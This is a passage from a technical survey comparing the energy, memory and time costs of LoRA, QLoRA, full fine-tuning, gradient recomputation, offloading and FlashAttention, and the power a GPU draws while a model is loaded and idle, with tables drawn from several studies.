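The times leave out the optimizer step, and this omission favours full fine-tuning. For TinyLlama, that step moves about 31 GB of data, which takes 15 to 20 milliseconds on an A100. Including it would close most of the gap at 1,024 tokens and about half of it at 512. For GPT2-xl at 1,024 tokens, the gap is 95 milliseconds and the optimizer step would take under 30, so LoRA would still be much slower. Ko also did not measure power. Memory-bound kernels may draw less power than large matrix multiplications, so a step that takes 20% longer may use less than 20% more energy.

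Another of Ko's tests suggests how much time the adapters add when fine-tuning a larger model. It compared LoRA with partial connection adaptation (PaCA), which trains selected columns of the original matrices and so has no separate adapter path. On one A6000 GPU, fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight LLaMA2 took 6 hours 4 minutes with PaCA and 7 hours 17 minutes with LoRA. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (52.0 and 52.2).

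### Energy measurements on small models

The most detailed energy comparison comes from Akhmetzhanov and Park's *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (2026). They fine-tuned four models with 1.1 to 1.7 billion weights on six tasks, using up to five methods, for 108 runs in total. All runs used the same random seed and the same RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. Software sampled the GPU every 100 milliseconds, and they calculated energy by multiplying average power by training time.

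Two of the models, TinyLlama and Qwen3 1.7B, are transformers, the design behind most language models. LoRA used less energy than full fine-tuning on every task (figures in Wh):

| Task | TinyLlama, full | TinyLlama, LoRA | Saving | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 178.3 | 83.6 | 53% | 291.0 | 128.9 | 56% |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 592.8 | 365.0 | 38% | 1,107.0 | 677.0 | 39% |
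| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 29.4 | 15.6 | 47% | 48.1 | 20.3 | 58% |
| LaMP-1 (citations) | 256.5 | 144.1 | 44% | 366.1 | 210.0 | 43% |
| LaMP-2 (film tags) | 213.7 | 129.3 | 39% | 342.7 | 214.2 | 37% |
| LaMP-3 (product ratings) | 1,104.0 | 660.9 | 40% | 1,802.0 | 1,114.7 | 38% |

The other two models, Mamba and Mamba-2, process text with a different mechanism. LoRA saved 11–31% on those.

The study used only one seed, so it has no true repeats, but comparing LoRA with LoRA+ shows roughly how much the energy measurements vary. LoRA+ does the same computation as LoRA and differs only in using a higher learning rate for matrix B. For the two transformers, the energy use of the two methods differed by no more than about 5% on any task, far less than the savings in the table. One result for Mamba-2 differed by 21%, so individual figures can still be quite inaccurate.

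All twelve transformer savings exceed the one-third saving that the arithmetic explains. The optimizer step probably accounts for some of the difference. It uses the same energy however short the texts are, and the savings were largest on SST-2 and STS-B, which consist of short sentences. Akhmetzhanov and Park also attached adapters only to the four attention matrices in each transformer layer, so the other matrices had no adapter overhead. Saving checkpoints may have contributed too. In the sentence tasks, the software compared versions of the model every 200 steps, and if it saved each one, full fine-tuning had to write far more data.

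Qwen3 on STS-B looks like a special case. Full fine-tuning took 12.6 minutes at an average of 229 W, and LoRA took 3.3 minutes at 367 W. The low power during full fine-tuning suggests that the GPU spent much of that run waiting, so LoRA's 58% energy saving may be due more to a stall in that run than to LoRA itself.

The number of trained weights poorly predicts energy use. BitFit, which trains little more than the small constants added inside each layer, updated 90,000 weights in TinyLlama, compared with LoRA's 4.5 million, but used slightly more energy on SST-2 (90.6 Wh). Once a method skips the large gradient multiplication, training even fewer weights saves very little energy.

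Energy use can fall even when reported memory use does not. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on SST-2 with LoRA used 56% less energy than full fine-tuning, but peak memory rose from 22,587 MB to 23,978 MB. For TinyLlama on STS-B, energy fell by 47% while peak memory almost doubled, from 12,444 MB to 24,039 MB. These readings probably overstate the memory LoRA needed, because PyTorch, the library that ran the training, keeps memory reserved after it has finished using it, and the GPU's monitoring software counts that memory as occupied. LoRA+ needs the same memory as LoRA, but its reading for Qwen3 on SST-2 was almost 4 GB lower.

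The savings are for a fixed number of passes through the data, and the resulting models were not always equally good. On SST-2, TinyLlama was 95.9% accurate with LoRA and 95.4% with full fine-tuning. On LaMP-2, Qwen3 reached 57.9% with LoRA and 72.3% with full fine-tuning. LoRA+ raised the LoRA result to 69.9% and used 1% more energy. LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same learning rate, although LoRA often needs a higher one, so better settings might have closed more of the gap.

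### Why another study found no saving

In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) trained models to find reporting obligations in European Union law. Two of them were versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model with 110 million weights. Using CodeCarbon, they found that five training runs with different random seeds used 0.065–0.076 kWh in total, whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. They explain that the adapters lengthened training, which cancelled the saving. That range allows a difference of up to 17% between the two methods, far less than the 37–58% above.

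LoRA also produced models with lower F1 scores, which fall when a model misses obligations or raises false alarms. The general version of BERT scored 0.773 with LoRA and 0.865 with full fine-tuning. The version trained on legal text scored 0.791 with LoRA and 0.883 with full fine-tuning.

The size of the job probably explains most of the disagreement. With 16 sentences per batch, averaging 37 words each, a training step covers roughly 800 tokens. Full fine-tuning needs about 0.5 trillion operations per step, which an H100 could do in half a millisecond. The reported energy is roughly 10 to 13 J per step. If the machine drew 300 W, each step lasted about 40 milliseconds, and arithmetic took up very little of that time. Most of the time must have gone on starting kernels, preparing data and running multiplications too small to fill the GPU. Removing a third of the arithmetic would then save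 almost nothing, and every adapter adds more small kernels.

The difference narrows further when the measurement includes the CPU and main memory, which draw about the same power under either method. CodeCarbon includes them in its total, while Akhmetzhanov and Park counted only the GPU.

Ko found LoRA slower than full fine-tuning on TinyLlama, while Akhmetzhanov and Park found it faster. Batch size cannot explain the difference, because both studies fed the model at most a few thousand tokens at a time. But Ko left out the optimizer step and used a GPU with about twice the RTX 4090's peak rate for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. On a faster GPU, LoRA saves less time by skipping multiplication, while starting the adapter's kernels takes about as long. The two studies may also have placed the adapters differently. Akhmetzhanov and Park adapted four matrices per layer. Ko adapted seven in the LLaMA2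 test but does not list the ones he adapted for TinyLlama.

### Larger models on data-centre GPUs

Evidence on larger models mostly concerns time, power or the number of GPUs. It is harder to find a direct comparison of energy.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of 1,788 runs of full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA (LoRA on 4-bit weights), mainly on sets of four L40S, A100, H100 or H200 GPUs. QLoRA was slower and used more energy than either of the other methods. The paper does not rank LoRA against full fine-tuning in its written findings. It reports that larger batches used less energy per token because they spread fixed overhead over more tokens.

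*EfficientLLM* (Yuan, Sun et al., 2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on a cluster of GH200 and H200 GPUs. Its "average energy consumption" is in watts, so it is average power. For models with 1 to 3 billion weights, full fine-tuning drew the most power and LoRA the third least. But full fine-tuning also had the highest throughput, with LoRA second, so the rankings alone cannot show which used less energy.

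LoRA's clearest advantage for large models is that they fit on fewer GPUs. According to *ChronoLLM* (2025), full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model usually needs more than eight H100s, while LoRA needs about four. Using fewer GPUs does not cut energy in the same proportion, since more GPUs can finish the same work sooner. In tests on 8 and 16 H100s, Zhu and colleagues found that running more LoRA jobs, each on fewer GPUs, gave 1.18 and 1.25 times the throughput of spreading each job over more GPUs.

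### Fused kernels and shared training

Much of the adapter overhead comes from software that can be improved. Zhu and colleagues wrote fused kernels, which combine several steps in one program so that the GPU need not write out a large array and read it back. One kernel combines dropout with the multiplication by A. Another multiplies by W and adds the adapter's contribution before writing the output. Between these two kernels, the GPU stores only the small product XA, which has r numbers per token.

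Fusing the steps cut memory traffic by 34–37% and made the LoRA layers 1.27 times as fast on average. That speedup would reduce LoRA's time in the estimate above from 3.4 units to about 2.6, less than the 3 units for full fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, overall training was 1.26 times as fast on average. Zhu and colleagues did not measure energy, but less traffic and a shorter run should both reduce it.

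They also trained several adapters together. LoRA never changes the original weights, so four jobs can share one copy of them, which is not possible with full fine-tuning. Sharing helps most when a model is split across GPUs by layer, because each GPU has to wait for results from the one before. A standard system that trained the adapters one after another left the GPUs idle 49% of the time. Training four together cut this to 11%. Combined with the fused kernels, it raised throughput by a factor of up to 1.96, and by 1.64 on average for the 70-billion-weight model.

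Removing idle time reduces a job's energy use by a smaller percentage than its duration, because a GPU draws less power when idle than when working. Suppose a GPU draws 600 W while working and 120 W while waiting. For each hour of work, cutting the idle share from 49% to 11% shortens the job by 42%, from 1.95 hours to 1.12, but lowers its energy use by only 14%, from about 714 Wh to 615 Wh. The energy saving is larger if the GPU keeps checking for new data while it waits, because checking draws more than idle power.

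### Steps and trials

A cheaper training step does not guarantee a cheaper project. The total is

energy = energy per step × steps per run × number of runs

and LoRA can increase the last two. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on technical texts about energy, with four A100s and the same batch size for both methods. Training stopped when the model no longer improved on held-out text. Full fine-tuning stopped after 3,040 steps, which took about six days, and LoRA after 4,400, or 45% more. If each LoRA step used a third less energy, the LoRA run would have saved only about 4% in total. Its final error on the held-out text was also slightly higher (a loss of 0.759, compared with 0.72).

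In federated training, several machines each train on their own data and regularly combine their results. *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2026) found that increasing the number of training steps between combinations from 10 to 100 raised energy use six- to eightfold. The number of steps accounted for 85–91% of the variation in energy use, and model size for less than 10%. That split partly reflects the design of the experiment, in which the number of steps varied tenfold but model size only from 135 million to 360 million weights.

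The number of runs can matter even more. *ChronoLLM* notes that LoRA takes more trial and error than full fine-tuning, which tolerates a wider range of settings and often needs fewer passes through the data. Koniaris and colleagues ran 50 trials of five runs each to find good settings for each combination of BERT model and method. If those runs were similar to the final ones, each search used about 3.3–3.8 kWh, fifty times the figure they report for training. If a LoRA run uses half the energy of a full fine-tuning run, LoRA saves no energy overall when it needs twice as many trials.

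A short test can replace much of the guesswork about which method will use less energy. Each method runs for a few hundred steps at the intended batch size and text length, with the optimizer step included, while the energy per step is measured. Multiplying that figure by the number of steps each method needs to reach the same quality, and by the expected number of trials, gives an estimate for the whole project.

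## Fine-tuning when memory is short: 4-bit weights, recomputation and offloading

LoRA removes most of the memory needed for training state, but a run can still be too large for the GPU. Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen weights and the activations, which are intermediate results needed for the backward pass. Storing the weights in 4 bits shrinks them, recomputation reduces the number of activations kept in memory, and offloading moves weights or activations to the server's main memory or disk. If the job would have fit on the GPU without them, all three techniques usually raise the job's energy use. They can lower it when they let the job run on fewer GPUs.

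### What QLoRA does in one layer

Take a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or 16.8 million weights, which fill 33.6 MB at 16 bits. QLoRA, or LoRA on 4-bit weights, usually stores them in a format called NF4, which allows only 16 values, spaced more closely near zero because most weights are small. Qi, Jiang and Annavaram (2026), in *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference*, explain that NF4 stores a 4-bit code for each weight and a scaling factor for each block of 64. The codes take up 8.4 MB. A training step then goes as follows:

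1. The GPU looks up each code in a table of 16 values, multiplies the result by the block's scaling factor, and writes a temporary 16-bit copy of the matrix.
2. It multiplies the layer's input by this copy and adds the adapter's contribution, as in ordinary LoRA. Then it discards the copy, because keeping one for every layer would undo the memory saving.
3. In the backward pass, the error signal has to go through the same matrix, so the GPU converts the codes again and multiplies again.
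4. It updates the adapter, which stays in a wider format, and leaves the codes unchanged.

QLoRA therefore saves no arithmetic. Wang and colleagues count the same matrix multiplications for it as for LoRA. Each conversion also adds about 42 MB of memory traffic (8.4 MB read and 33.6 MB written), which takes an H100 at least 12.5 microseconds. That is under 5% of the time needed to multiply a batch of 8,192 tokens by the matrix, but about 70% of the time for 512 tokens. The conversion time per pass is fixed because the number of weights does not depend on the batch. When Qi and colleagues ran a 32-billion-weight model on an A100, the conversions took about 13 seconds in total whether the batch held 2 prompts or 64.

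### How much energy QLoRA adds

Akhmetzhanov and Park included QLoRA in their comparison on an RTX 4090. For TinyLlama on SST-2, it cut peak memory from 16,480 MB to 4,225 MB but raised energy from 83.6 Wh to 147.3 Wh. It used more energy than LoRA in all twelve comparisons:

| Task | TinyLlama, QLoRA energy | Change from LoRA | Change in peak memory | Qwen3 1.7B, QLoRA energy | Change from LoRA | Change in peak memory |
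|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 147.3 Wh | +76% | −12.3 GB | 214.2 Wh | +66% | −16.2 GB |
| QNLI | 567.6 Wh | +55% | −11.9 GB | 1,029.9 Wh | +52% | −12.6 GB |
| STS-B | 26.1 Wh | +67% | −15.1 GB | 33.4 Wh | +65% | −16.3 GB |
| LaMP-1 | 187.6 Wh | +30% | −0.6 GB | 263.7 Wh | +26% | −2.7 GB |
| LaMP-2 | 157.2 Wh | +22% | −0.6 GB | 249.3 Wh | +16% | −3.6 GB |
| LaMP-3 | 803.6 Wh | +22% | −0.8 GB | 1,317.9 Wh | +18% | −0.9 GB |

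Quantization accounts for at most 1.7 GB of the 12.3 GB of memory saved on SST-2, because TinyLlama's weights take 2.2 GB at 16 bits and 0.55 GB at 4 bits. The study does not explain the rest. Recomputation is a likely cause, because PEFT, the library that ran the adapters, turns it on by default in its standard function for preparing 4-bit models. On the three LaMP tasks, memory fell by roughly what smaller weights would save, and energy rose by only 16–30%. That range is probably a better estimate of the extra energy used by 4-bit weights alone, although the LaMP runs also used smaller batches and longer texts.

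Timings on another GPU point to a similar range. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) compared 16-bit LoRA with QLoRA on a V100, using five models with about 1 to 7 billion weights and alternating the methods within each session. LoRA completed 17–42% more steps per second. The smaller weights could account for all of QLoRA's memory savings, and accuracy was nearly the same. Islam did not measure energy, and time may overstate the difference in energy use. On LaMP-1, QLoRA lengthened TinyLlama's training by 70%, but average power fell from 369 W to 283 W, so energy rose by only 30%.

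Toktassyn and Park (2026), in *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs*, found that QLoRA used less energy than LoRA on three of four small image classifiers and 6% more on the fourth. On ViT-Small, which has 22 million weights, QLoRA used 59.8 Wh and LoRA 79.2 Wh. Converting weights only adds work, so something else must have made QLoRA faster. LoRA may have calculated with 32-bit numbers and QLoRA with 16-bit ones. The result is weak evidence about language models, for which Wang and colleagues also found that QLoRA used more energy than LoRA.

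Better software can make conversion faster. The standard kernel finds each value through a series of yes-or-no comparisons and repeatedly fetches the table from GPU memory. Qi and colleagues moved the table into fast memory on the chip and used each code directly as an index, which made conversion 2.0 to 2.2 times as fast in inference tests. If conversion causes all of QLoRA's extra training time, halving conversion time would reduce the 17–42% increase reported by Islam to about 8–21%. *FourTune* (2026) describes kernels for image-generating models. These kernels avoid the 16-bit copy by multiplying directly in 4 bits, and they combine this step with the adapter's computation.

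Keeping some layers at 16 bits also helps. When Islam did this for a fifth of the layers, training became 4.8% faster on average, but the 7-billion-weight model needed 0.5 GiB more memory. The choice of layers made no measurable difference to accuracy.

### Recomputing activations

Recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, usually keeps only the input to each layer and recalculates the other activations in the backward pass, as *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) describes. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so these inputs take 2.1 GB for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), recomputation cut the total memory for fully fine-tuning this model on eight A100s from 292.8 GB to 193.1 GB.

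The price is an extra forward pass, or two more operations per weight per token:

| Method | Forward | Backward | Total | Total with recomputation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 33% |
| LoRA | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 50% |

The percentage is higher for LoRA because LoRA needs fewer operations to begin with. With recomputation, LoRA needs as many operations as full fine-tuning without it. If both methods recompute, LoRA's saving in arithmetic shrinks from a third to a quarter. Recomputation also requires QLoRA to convert its weights a third time.

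Recomputation increases the computation in a LoRA step by a smaller fraction on long texts, where attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, makes up more of the total. Let L be the computation for the weight multiplications in the forward pass, and A the computation for attention in the same pass. By Wang and colleagues' count, a LoRA step takes 2L + 3A, ignoring the small adapter, and recomputation adds L + A. The increase is therefore about a half when A is small relative to L, and falls towards a third as A grows.

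Toktassyn and Park measured 17–44% more energy use when they recomputed every layer of two image classifiers. Starting recomputation partway through the forward pass, once memory use passed half of a 2 GB budget, reduced peak memory by 43–79% and added 9–30% to energy use. This suited models whose layers need similar amounts of memory, but worked badly on one whose early layers alone nearly filled the budget.

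*Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) argues that recomputation can save energy overall, because the freed memory allows a larger batch that keeps the GPU busier. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest when this is true. For QLoRA on H200s, they found that energy per token was proportional to

0.7555 + 1.2552 ÷ B

where B is the number of sequences a GPU processes at once. Raising B from 1 to 4 cuts energy per token by 47%, which more than pays for 50% more arithmetic. Raising it from 8 to 16 saves only 9%.

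Training only the upper part of the model saves both memory and time. If the lower layers have no adapters, the backward pass can stop early, and the GPU doesn't need to keep those layers' activations. In one of Islam's tests without recomputation, putting adapters in only the top 70% of layers made training 42% faster than QLoRA and used 23% less memory. However, average accuracy for that model was about 71%, compared with about 75% when every layer had an adapter.

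### FlashAttention: recomputation that saves energy

FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, also recomputes, but it saves time as well as memory. An ordinary attention kernel calculates a table of scores, one for every pair of tokens, writes it to GPU memory and reads it back later. For 8,192 tokens, the table holds 67 million scores and takes up 134 MB, and each layer typically has dozens of these tables. FlashAttention calculates the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's own fast memory, so it never writes out the whole table. It recalculates the blocks in the backward pass. Zhu and colleagues list it among the fused kernels that speed up training by reducing memory transfers.

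This works because recalculating a score is faster than reading it from memory. A score is the dot product of two lists of typically 128 numbers, which takes 256 operations, and an H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one 16-bit number. At the H100 rates that Vartziotis and colleagues use, recalculating a score also takes less energy than reading it, about 133 picojoules compared with 187. The ordinary kernel has to write the score to memory as well, which takes further time and energy.

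Most other activations take much more computation to recalculate. Recalculating each output of the 4,096 by 4,096 layer above requires 8,192 operations, which take about 14 times as long as reading the stored result. This is why gradient checkpointing usually increases energy use, while FlashAttention reduces it.

### Offloading to main memory or disk

Offloading keeps some of the job's data outside the GPU and copies it in when needed. Copying is slow because a current PCIe link between the GPU and the rest of the server carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, about a fiftieth of the bandwidth of an H100's own memory.

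Suppose an H100 runs LoRA on a model with 8 billion weights, all stored in the server's main memory. The GPU must fetch 16 GB for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, which takes half a second in total. At the GPU's peak rate, the arithmetic for 4,096 tokens takes only 0.13 seconds, so the GPU is idle for nearly three-quarters of the step. If it draws 600 W while working and 120 W while idle, the transfers raise its energy per step from about 80 J to 124 J. If the rest of the server draws 400 W throughout the step, the total rises from about 130 J to 320 J, and measuring only the GPU would miss most of the increase.

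Larger batches can hide the delay, because the GPU can compute one layer while it fetches the next. At these rates, about 15,000 tokens per pass would keep the GPU busy throughout, and a slower link would require more.

In full fine-tuning, the optimizer's data is a better candidate for offloading. Adam's running averages and higher-precision copy of the weights take up 12 of the 16 bytes per weight, or 96 GB for this model, and only the update step needs them. The GPU can send its gradients to the CPU, which updates the weights and sends them back. This moves 32 GB per update instead of per batch, so processing several batches before each update reduces the data moved per batch. But the CPU then uses more energy. QLoRA can use a milder version called a paged optimizer, which moves data out only when the GPU runs short of memory. This reduces peaks in memory use (Seregina, Lalanda and Vega,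 2025, *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR*), though an adapter's optimizer data is small anyway.

Disk offloading can make training possible on very modest hardware. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) describes a method that trains a small side network on the activations of a frozen model. The GPU loads one frozen layer at a time, runs the whole data set through it and writes the results to disk. This took about 200 GB of storage for 30,000 sequences, and a very low-end GPU could complete the training within a few days.

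A low-power GPU can still use a lot of energy over several days. Running at 75 W for three days takes 5.4 kWh, which an H100 at 700 W would use in just under eight hours. But this method saves computation if training makes several passes through the data, because the frozen model has to process each text only once.

### When the 16-bit job needs more GPUs

The language-model energy comparisons above used the same number of GPUs for LoRA and QLoRA. That is the wrong comparison for a user whose 16-bit job does not fit in their GPU's memory, because their alternative to QLoRA is a bigger GPU or a second one. For example, Islam found that the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model took 27.5 GiB at 16 bits, too much for a 24 GB card, while the whole QLoRA run peaked at 12.4 GiB.

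The difference is larger for Llama 3.1 70B, which needs at least 14 GPUs of 80 GB for full fine-tuning and 2 for LoRA. *Train Small, Infer Large* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts full fine-tuning at over 1,178 GB, or 15 GPUs, including the memory for one text of about 4,000 tokens. LoRA needs a second GPU because the 16-bit weights alone take 140 GB, although the paper says it can run on one. At 4 bits, the weights take about 35 GB and fit on a single GPU.

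The following estimate compares the energy of the two jobs. It assumes 100 million training tokens and H100s that reach 40% of their peak rate and draw 600 W. It also assumes that each eight-GPU server draws 1 kW apart from its GPUs:

| | Full fine-tuning, 14 GPUs | LoRA, 2 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 29.5 | 19.7 |
| Running time | 2.1 hours | 9.8 hours |
| GPU energy | 17.7 kWh | 11.8 kWh |
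| Rest of the servers | 4.2 kWh | 9.8 kWh |
| Total | 21.9 kWh | 21.6 kWh |

LoRA uses a third less GPU energy here, entirely because it does a third less arithmetic. If the server runs no other jobs, LoRA's longer running time cancels the saving, even before counting the energy used by the six idle GPUs. If other jobs use those GPUs, LoRA's share of the server's energy falls to about 2.5 kWh and its total to 14.3 kWh.

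GPUs that share a model use energy while waiting for one another and exchanging results, and using fewer GPUs saves some of it. The estimate leaves out this energy, which would be greater with 14 GPUs than with 2.

The same losses determine whether QLoRA on one GPU uses less energy than LoRA on two. Suppose LoRA's calculations take 10 GPU-hours at 600 W, or 6 kWh. If the two GPUs take turns, each waits for as long as it works, which adds 10 GPU-hours at 120 W and brings the total to 7.2 kWh. QLoRA on one GPU avoids this waiting, but if conversion adds 16–30%, it uses 7.0–7.8 kWh, about the same as LoRA. LoRA would use less energy than QLoRA if better scheduling kept both GPUs busy, but more if the waiting GPUs drew much more than 120 W.

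### Choosing a method

A user who is short of memory should start with FlashAttention, which has no energy penalty on long texts. The next step depends on what fills the memory:

- If activations fill it, try a smaller batch before recomputation. By Wang and colleagues' formula, going from 16 sequences to 8 adds about 9% to energy per token, far less than recomputing every layer. Below about 4 sequences, recomputation may be cheaper. It should cover only as many layers as necessary.
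- If the weights fill it, store them in 4 bits, and use any spare memory to keep some layers at 16 bits.
- If the job still does not fit, offload the optimizer's data before the weights. Offloading weights makes sense mainly when each pass covers many thousands of tokens.

A user who has enough memory and wants to save energy should normally choose 16-bit LoRA, turn recomputation off and use a large batch. A library may turn recomputation on by default, so its settings are worth checking. QLoRA may be the better choice when it lets the job run on fewer GPUs. In that case, the user should measure the energy used over a few hundred steps with each method, counting every GPU the job reserves and the rest of the server.

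## Loading a model and keeping it ready

A server has to load a model before the model can answer requests. This cold start takes from about 20 seconds to several minutes, so operators often keep the model loaded between requests. An idle GPU draws more power with a model loaded than without one, but the model's size makes no measurable difference. A smaller model saves idle energy only if it lets the operator use fewer GPUs or one that draws less power.

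### From starting the server to the first token

In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed a cold start of Qwen2.5 7B, a 7-billion-weight model. They used an A6000 GPU and vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The server had never run the model before, and the start took 74.3 seconds:

| Step | What happens | Time |
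|---|---|---|
| Process start | The front end loads its software libraries | 7.5 s |
| Engine start | A second process loads the same libraries, opens a CUDA context and reads the model's description | 17.2 s |
| Weight loading | The server copies the weights from disk to main memory and on to the GPU | 6.9 s |
| Compilation | The software turns the model into kernels suited to the GPU | 24.4 s |
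| Memory profiling | A trial run shows how much memory is left for the KV cache | 12.6 s |
| Remainder | Mainly graph capture (recording the kernels of a decode step for quick replay) and the first token | 5.7 s |

A CUDA context is the state an Nvidia GPU holds for a program that has opened one, even when the program is idle.

Most of these steps run mainly on the CPU. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) found that vLLM kept at least one CPU core fully busy throughout start-up, but rarely more than two. Only memory profiling and graph capture depended mainly on the GPU. Replacing an L40S with an H100 made graph capture 1.2 times as fast but barely changed the other steps.

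None of these studies metered every step, but Vadari's power trace of an H100 gives a rough guide. The GPU probably draws about 72 W until the context opens and about 122 W afterwards, with short bursts above that during profiling and graph capture.

### Why estimates of weight loading differ

Kim and colleagues found that weight loading took 5–11% of a cold start, and Kabakibo and colleagues put it at about 7–10%. But *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that loading Qwen3 30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight model, into vLLM took 54% of the cold start, or 58 of 107 seconds.

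The studies differ in how much work they include besides loading the weights. Kim and colleagues compiled the model from scratch. Reusing saved kernels would have cut 27.2 seconds and raised weight loading's share of the total from 9% to about 15%. Yuan and colleagues had already saved the compiled results. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Tangram*, also restored a saved process and prepared the memory profile in advance. Loading then took most of the remaining time, and that loading time grew almost in proportion to model size.

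Kabakibo and colleagues also used saved kernels, so these cannot be the whole explanation. But their weight files were already in the server's main memory, and even a 16-billion-weight model loaded in about five seconds. Yuan and colleagues read a larger model over a network. Its weights take up about 60 GB at 16 bits. The slower of their two storage systems, rated at 20 GB per second, could deliver that in three seconds, but loading took 58 seconds, an average of only about 1 GB per second. Yuan and colleagues attribute the delay to vLLM reading one block of weights at a time, in sizes that suit the model's structure rather than the storage.

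These differences determine how much time quantization can save at start-up. If halving the size of the weights halves their loading time, quantization would save about 3.5 of the 74 seconds in the A6000 test, but 29 of the 107 seconds in the larger test.

### What a GPU draws while it waits

Vadari's *The Model Parking Tax* provides the most detailed evidence on idle power. It begins with 18 days of readings, taken every 30 seconds, from 14 H100s in two production servers. The GPUs were idle in 99.7% of the readings, which left 335,267 to analyse. The seven GPUs with a CUDA context drew 145.5 W on average, compared with 74.7 W for the seven without one. Among the GPUs with a context, memory use ranged from about 3 to 77 GB and showed no relationship with power.

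These records compare different GPUs, whose idle power varied by about 23 W for other reasons, such as cooling. Vadari therefore ran controlled tests on one GPU of each of four types. Each test measured the empty GPU, opened a context, and then filled the memory in steps:

| GPU | Empty | Context open | Added by context | Memory filled, up to | Change per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 71.8 W | 121.7 W | 49.9 W | 64 GB | −0.002 W |
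| A100 | 53.7 W | 80.0 W | 26.3 W | 72 GB | −0.001 W |
| L40S | 35.6 W | 102.7 W | 67.2 W | 40 GB | −0.002 W |
| B200 | 181.7 W | 233.6 W | 51.9 W | 32 GB | +0.019 W |

An open context added 26–67 W, compared with less than 1 W for filling the memory. Power rose most steeply with memory use on the B200, but Vadari tested the memory levels one after another, so gradual warming could have caused the increase. Even if the effect is real, filling all 180 GB would add about 3.4 W. An H100 drew almost the same power holding Qwen2.5 7B (121.48 W) as holding a 16 GB block of memory with no model in it (121.51 W).

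Shrinking a model therefore barely reduces the idle power of a GPU that holds no other model. Storing 8 billion weights in 4 bits instead of 16 frees 12 GB, which would save at most 0.2 W at the B200's rate.

The measurements in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) do not support its claim that differences in idle power are partly due to memory use. The team loaded models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on an RTX 4060 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and measured 12–26 W at idle. Mistral 7B idled at 16 W and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B at 25 W. One DeepSeek model idled at 17 W in one test and 26 W in another, with the same weights loaded both times.

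A loaded model can also raise idle power on a phone. *Tandem* (2026) measured a phone with a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for running AI models. With the screen off, loading the model raised the phone's power draw from 0.25 W to 0.76 W because the NPU stayed powered and kept its clocks at full speed. Keeping the model loaded for five minutes after a task used an extra 120–150 J, as much energy as 12–15 steps of text generation.

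### Why the contents of memory make no difference

Memory uses the same energy to refresh its cells and run its clock and control circuits whether it is full or empty. Opening rows to read or write data takes extra energy, but an idle model doesn't read or write any.

The extra power comes from higher clock speeds. When a program opens a context on an H100, the driver raises the processor clock from 345 to 1,980 MHz and keeps it there even when there is no work. Circuits use energy on every clock tick, and higher speeds usually also need a higher voltage. The L40S has the largest overhead of the four GPUs, probably because its clock rises the furthest, to 2,520 MHz.

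An idle GPU's power draw also depends on its memory clock. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) lowered the processor clock of an idle L40S, which cut its power from 105 W to 61 W. Lowering the memory clock as well cut it to 35 W. Some of the overhead therefore comes from the memory's higher clock speed rather than from how much data it holds.

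### When to unload and reload

Unloading the model closes its context and saves the extra idle power, but the next request then needs a cold start. Vadari calculates the length of idle time at which the two options use the same energy:

T* = P_load × t_load ÷ P_park

P_load is the average power during loading, t_load is the loading time, and P_park is the extra power the GPU draws while a context is open. Vadari's H100 took 29.7 seconds to load Qwen2.5 7B, mostly at about 71 W, and used about 2,500 J, an average of 84 W. Dividing that energy by a P_park of 49.9 W gives a break-even time of about 50 seconds. Vadari calculates 1.2 minutes by using the 124 W peak for the whole loading time.

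An empty GPU that stays switched on would have used about 2,130 J over the same 29.7 seconds. The reload used about 370 J more than that, and counting only this extra energy gives a break-even time of about 7 seconds. The reload takes longer than 7 seconds, so by this measure unloading saves GPU energy in any gap long enough to fit the reload.

Both answers leave out the energy used by the rest of the server, although the CPU does most of the loading. If unpacking the files raises the server's power draw by 100 W for 29.7 seconds, it adds about 3,000 J and lengthens the break-even time by a minute. Starting a complete server takes even longer. In Kim and colleagues' test, nearly 50 seconds passed between the end of engine start and the first token. The context was open throughout, so the GPU would use at least as much energy in that period as it would keeping the model loaded for the same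 time.

The length of the next gap between requests is usually unpredictable, so a sensible rule is to unload the model after it has been idle for T*. In the worst case, a request arrives just after unloading, and the server uses energy both to keep the model loaded while idle and to reload it, twice as much as the better choice would have used.

Vadari simulated this rule over 24 hours of artificial traffic, using a T* of 4.5 minutes for a 70-billion-weight model. The rule saved 8–23% of the GPU's energy compared with keeping the model loaded all day. In the best case, the server made 48 cold starts, which added an average of 4.5 seconds to each request. Vadari assumed that loading draws 300 W, far above the 84 W measured for the smaller model, so the simulation may understate the savings.

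### How often GPUs wait

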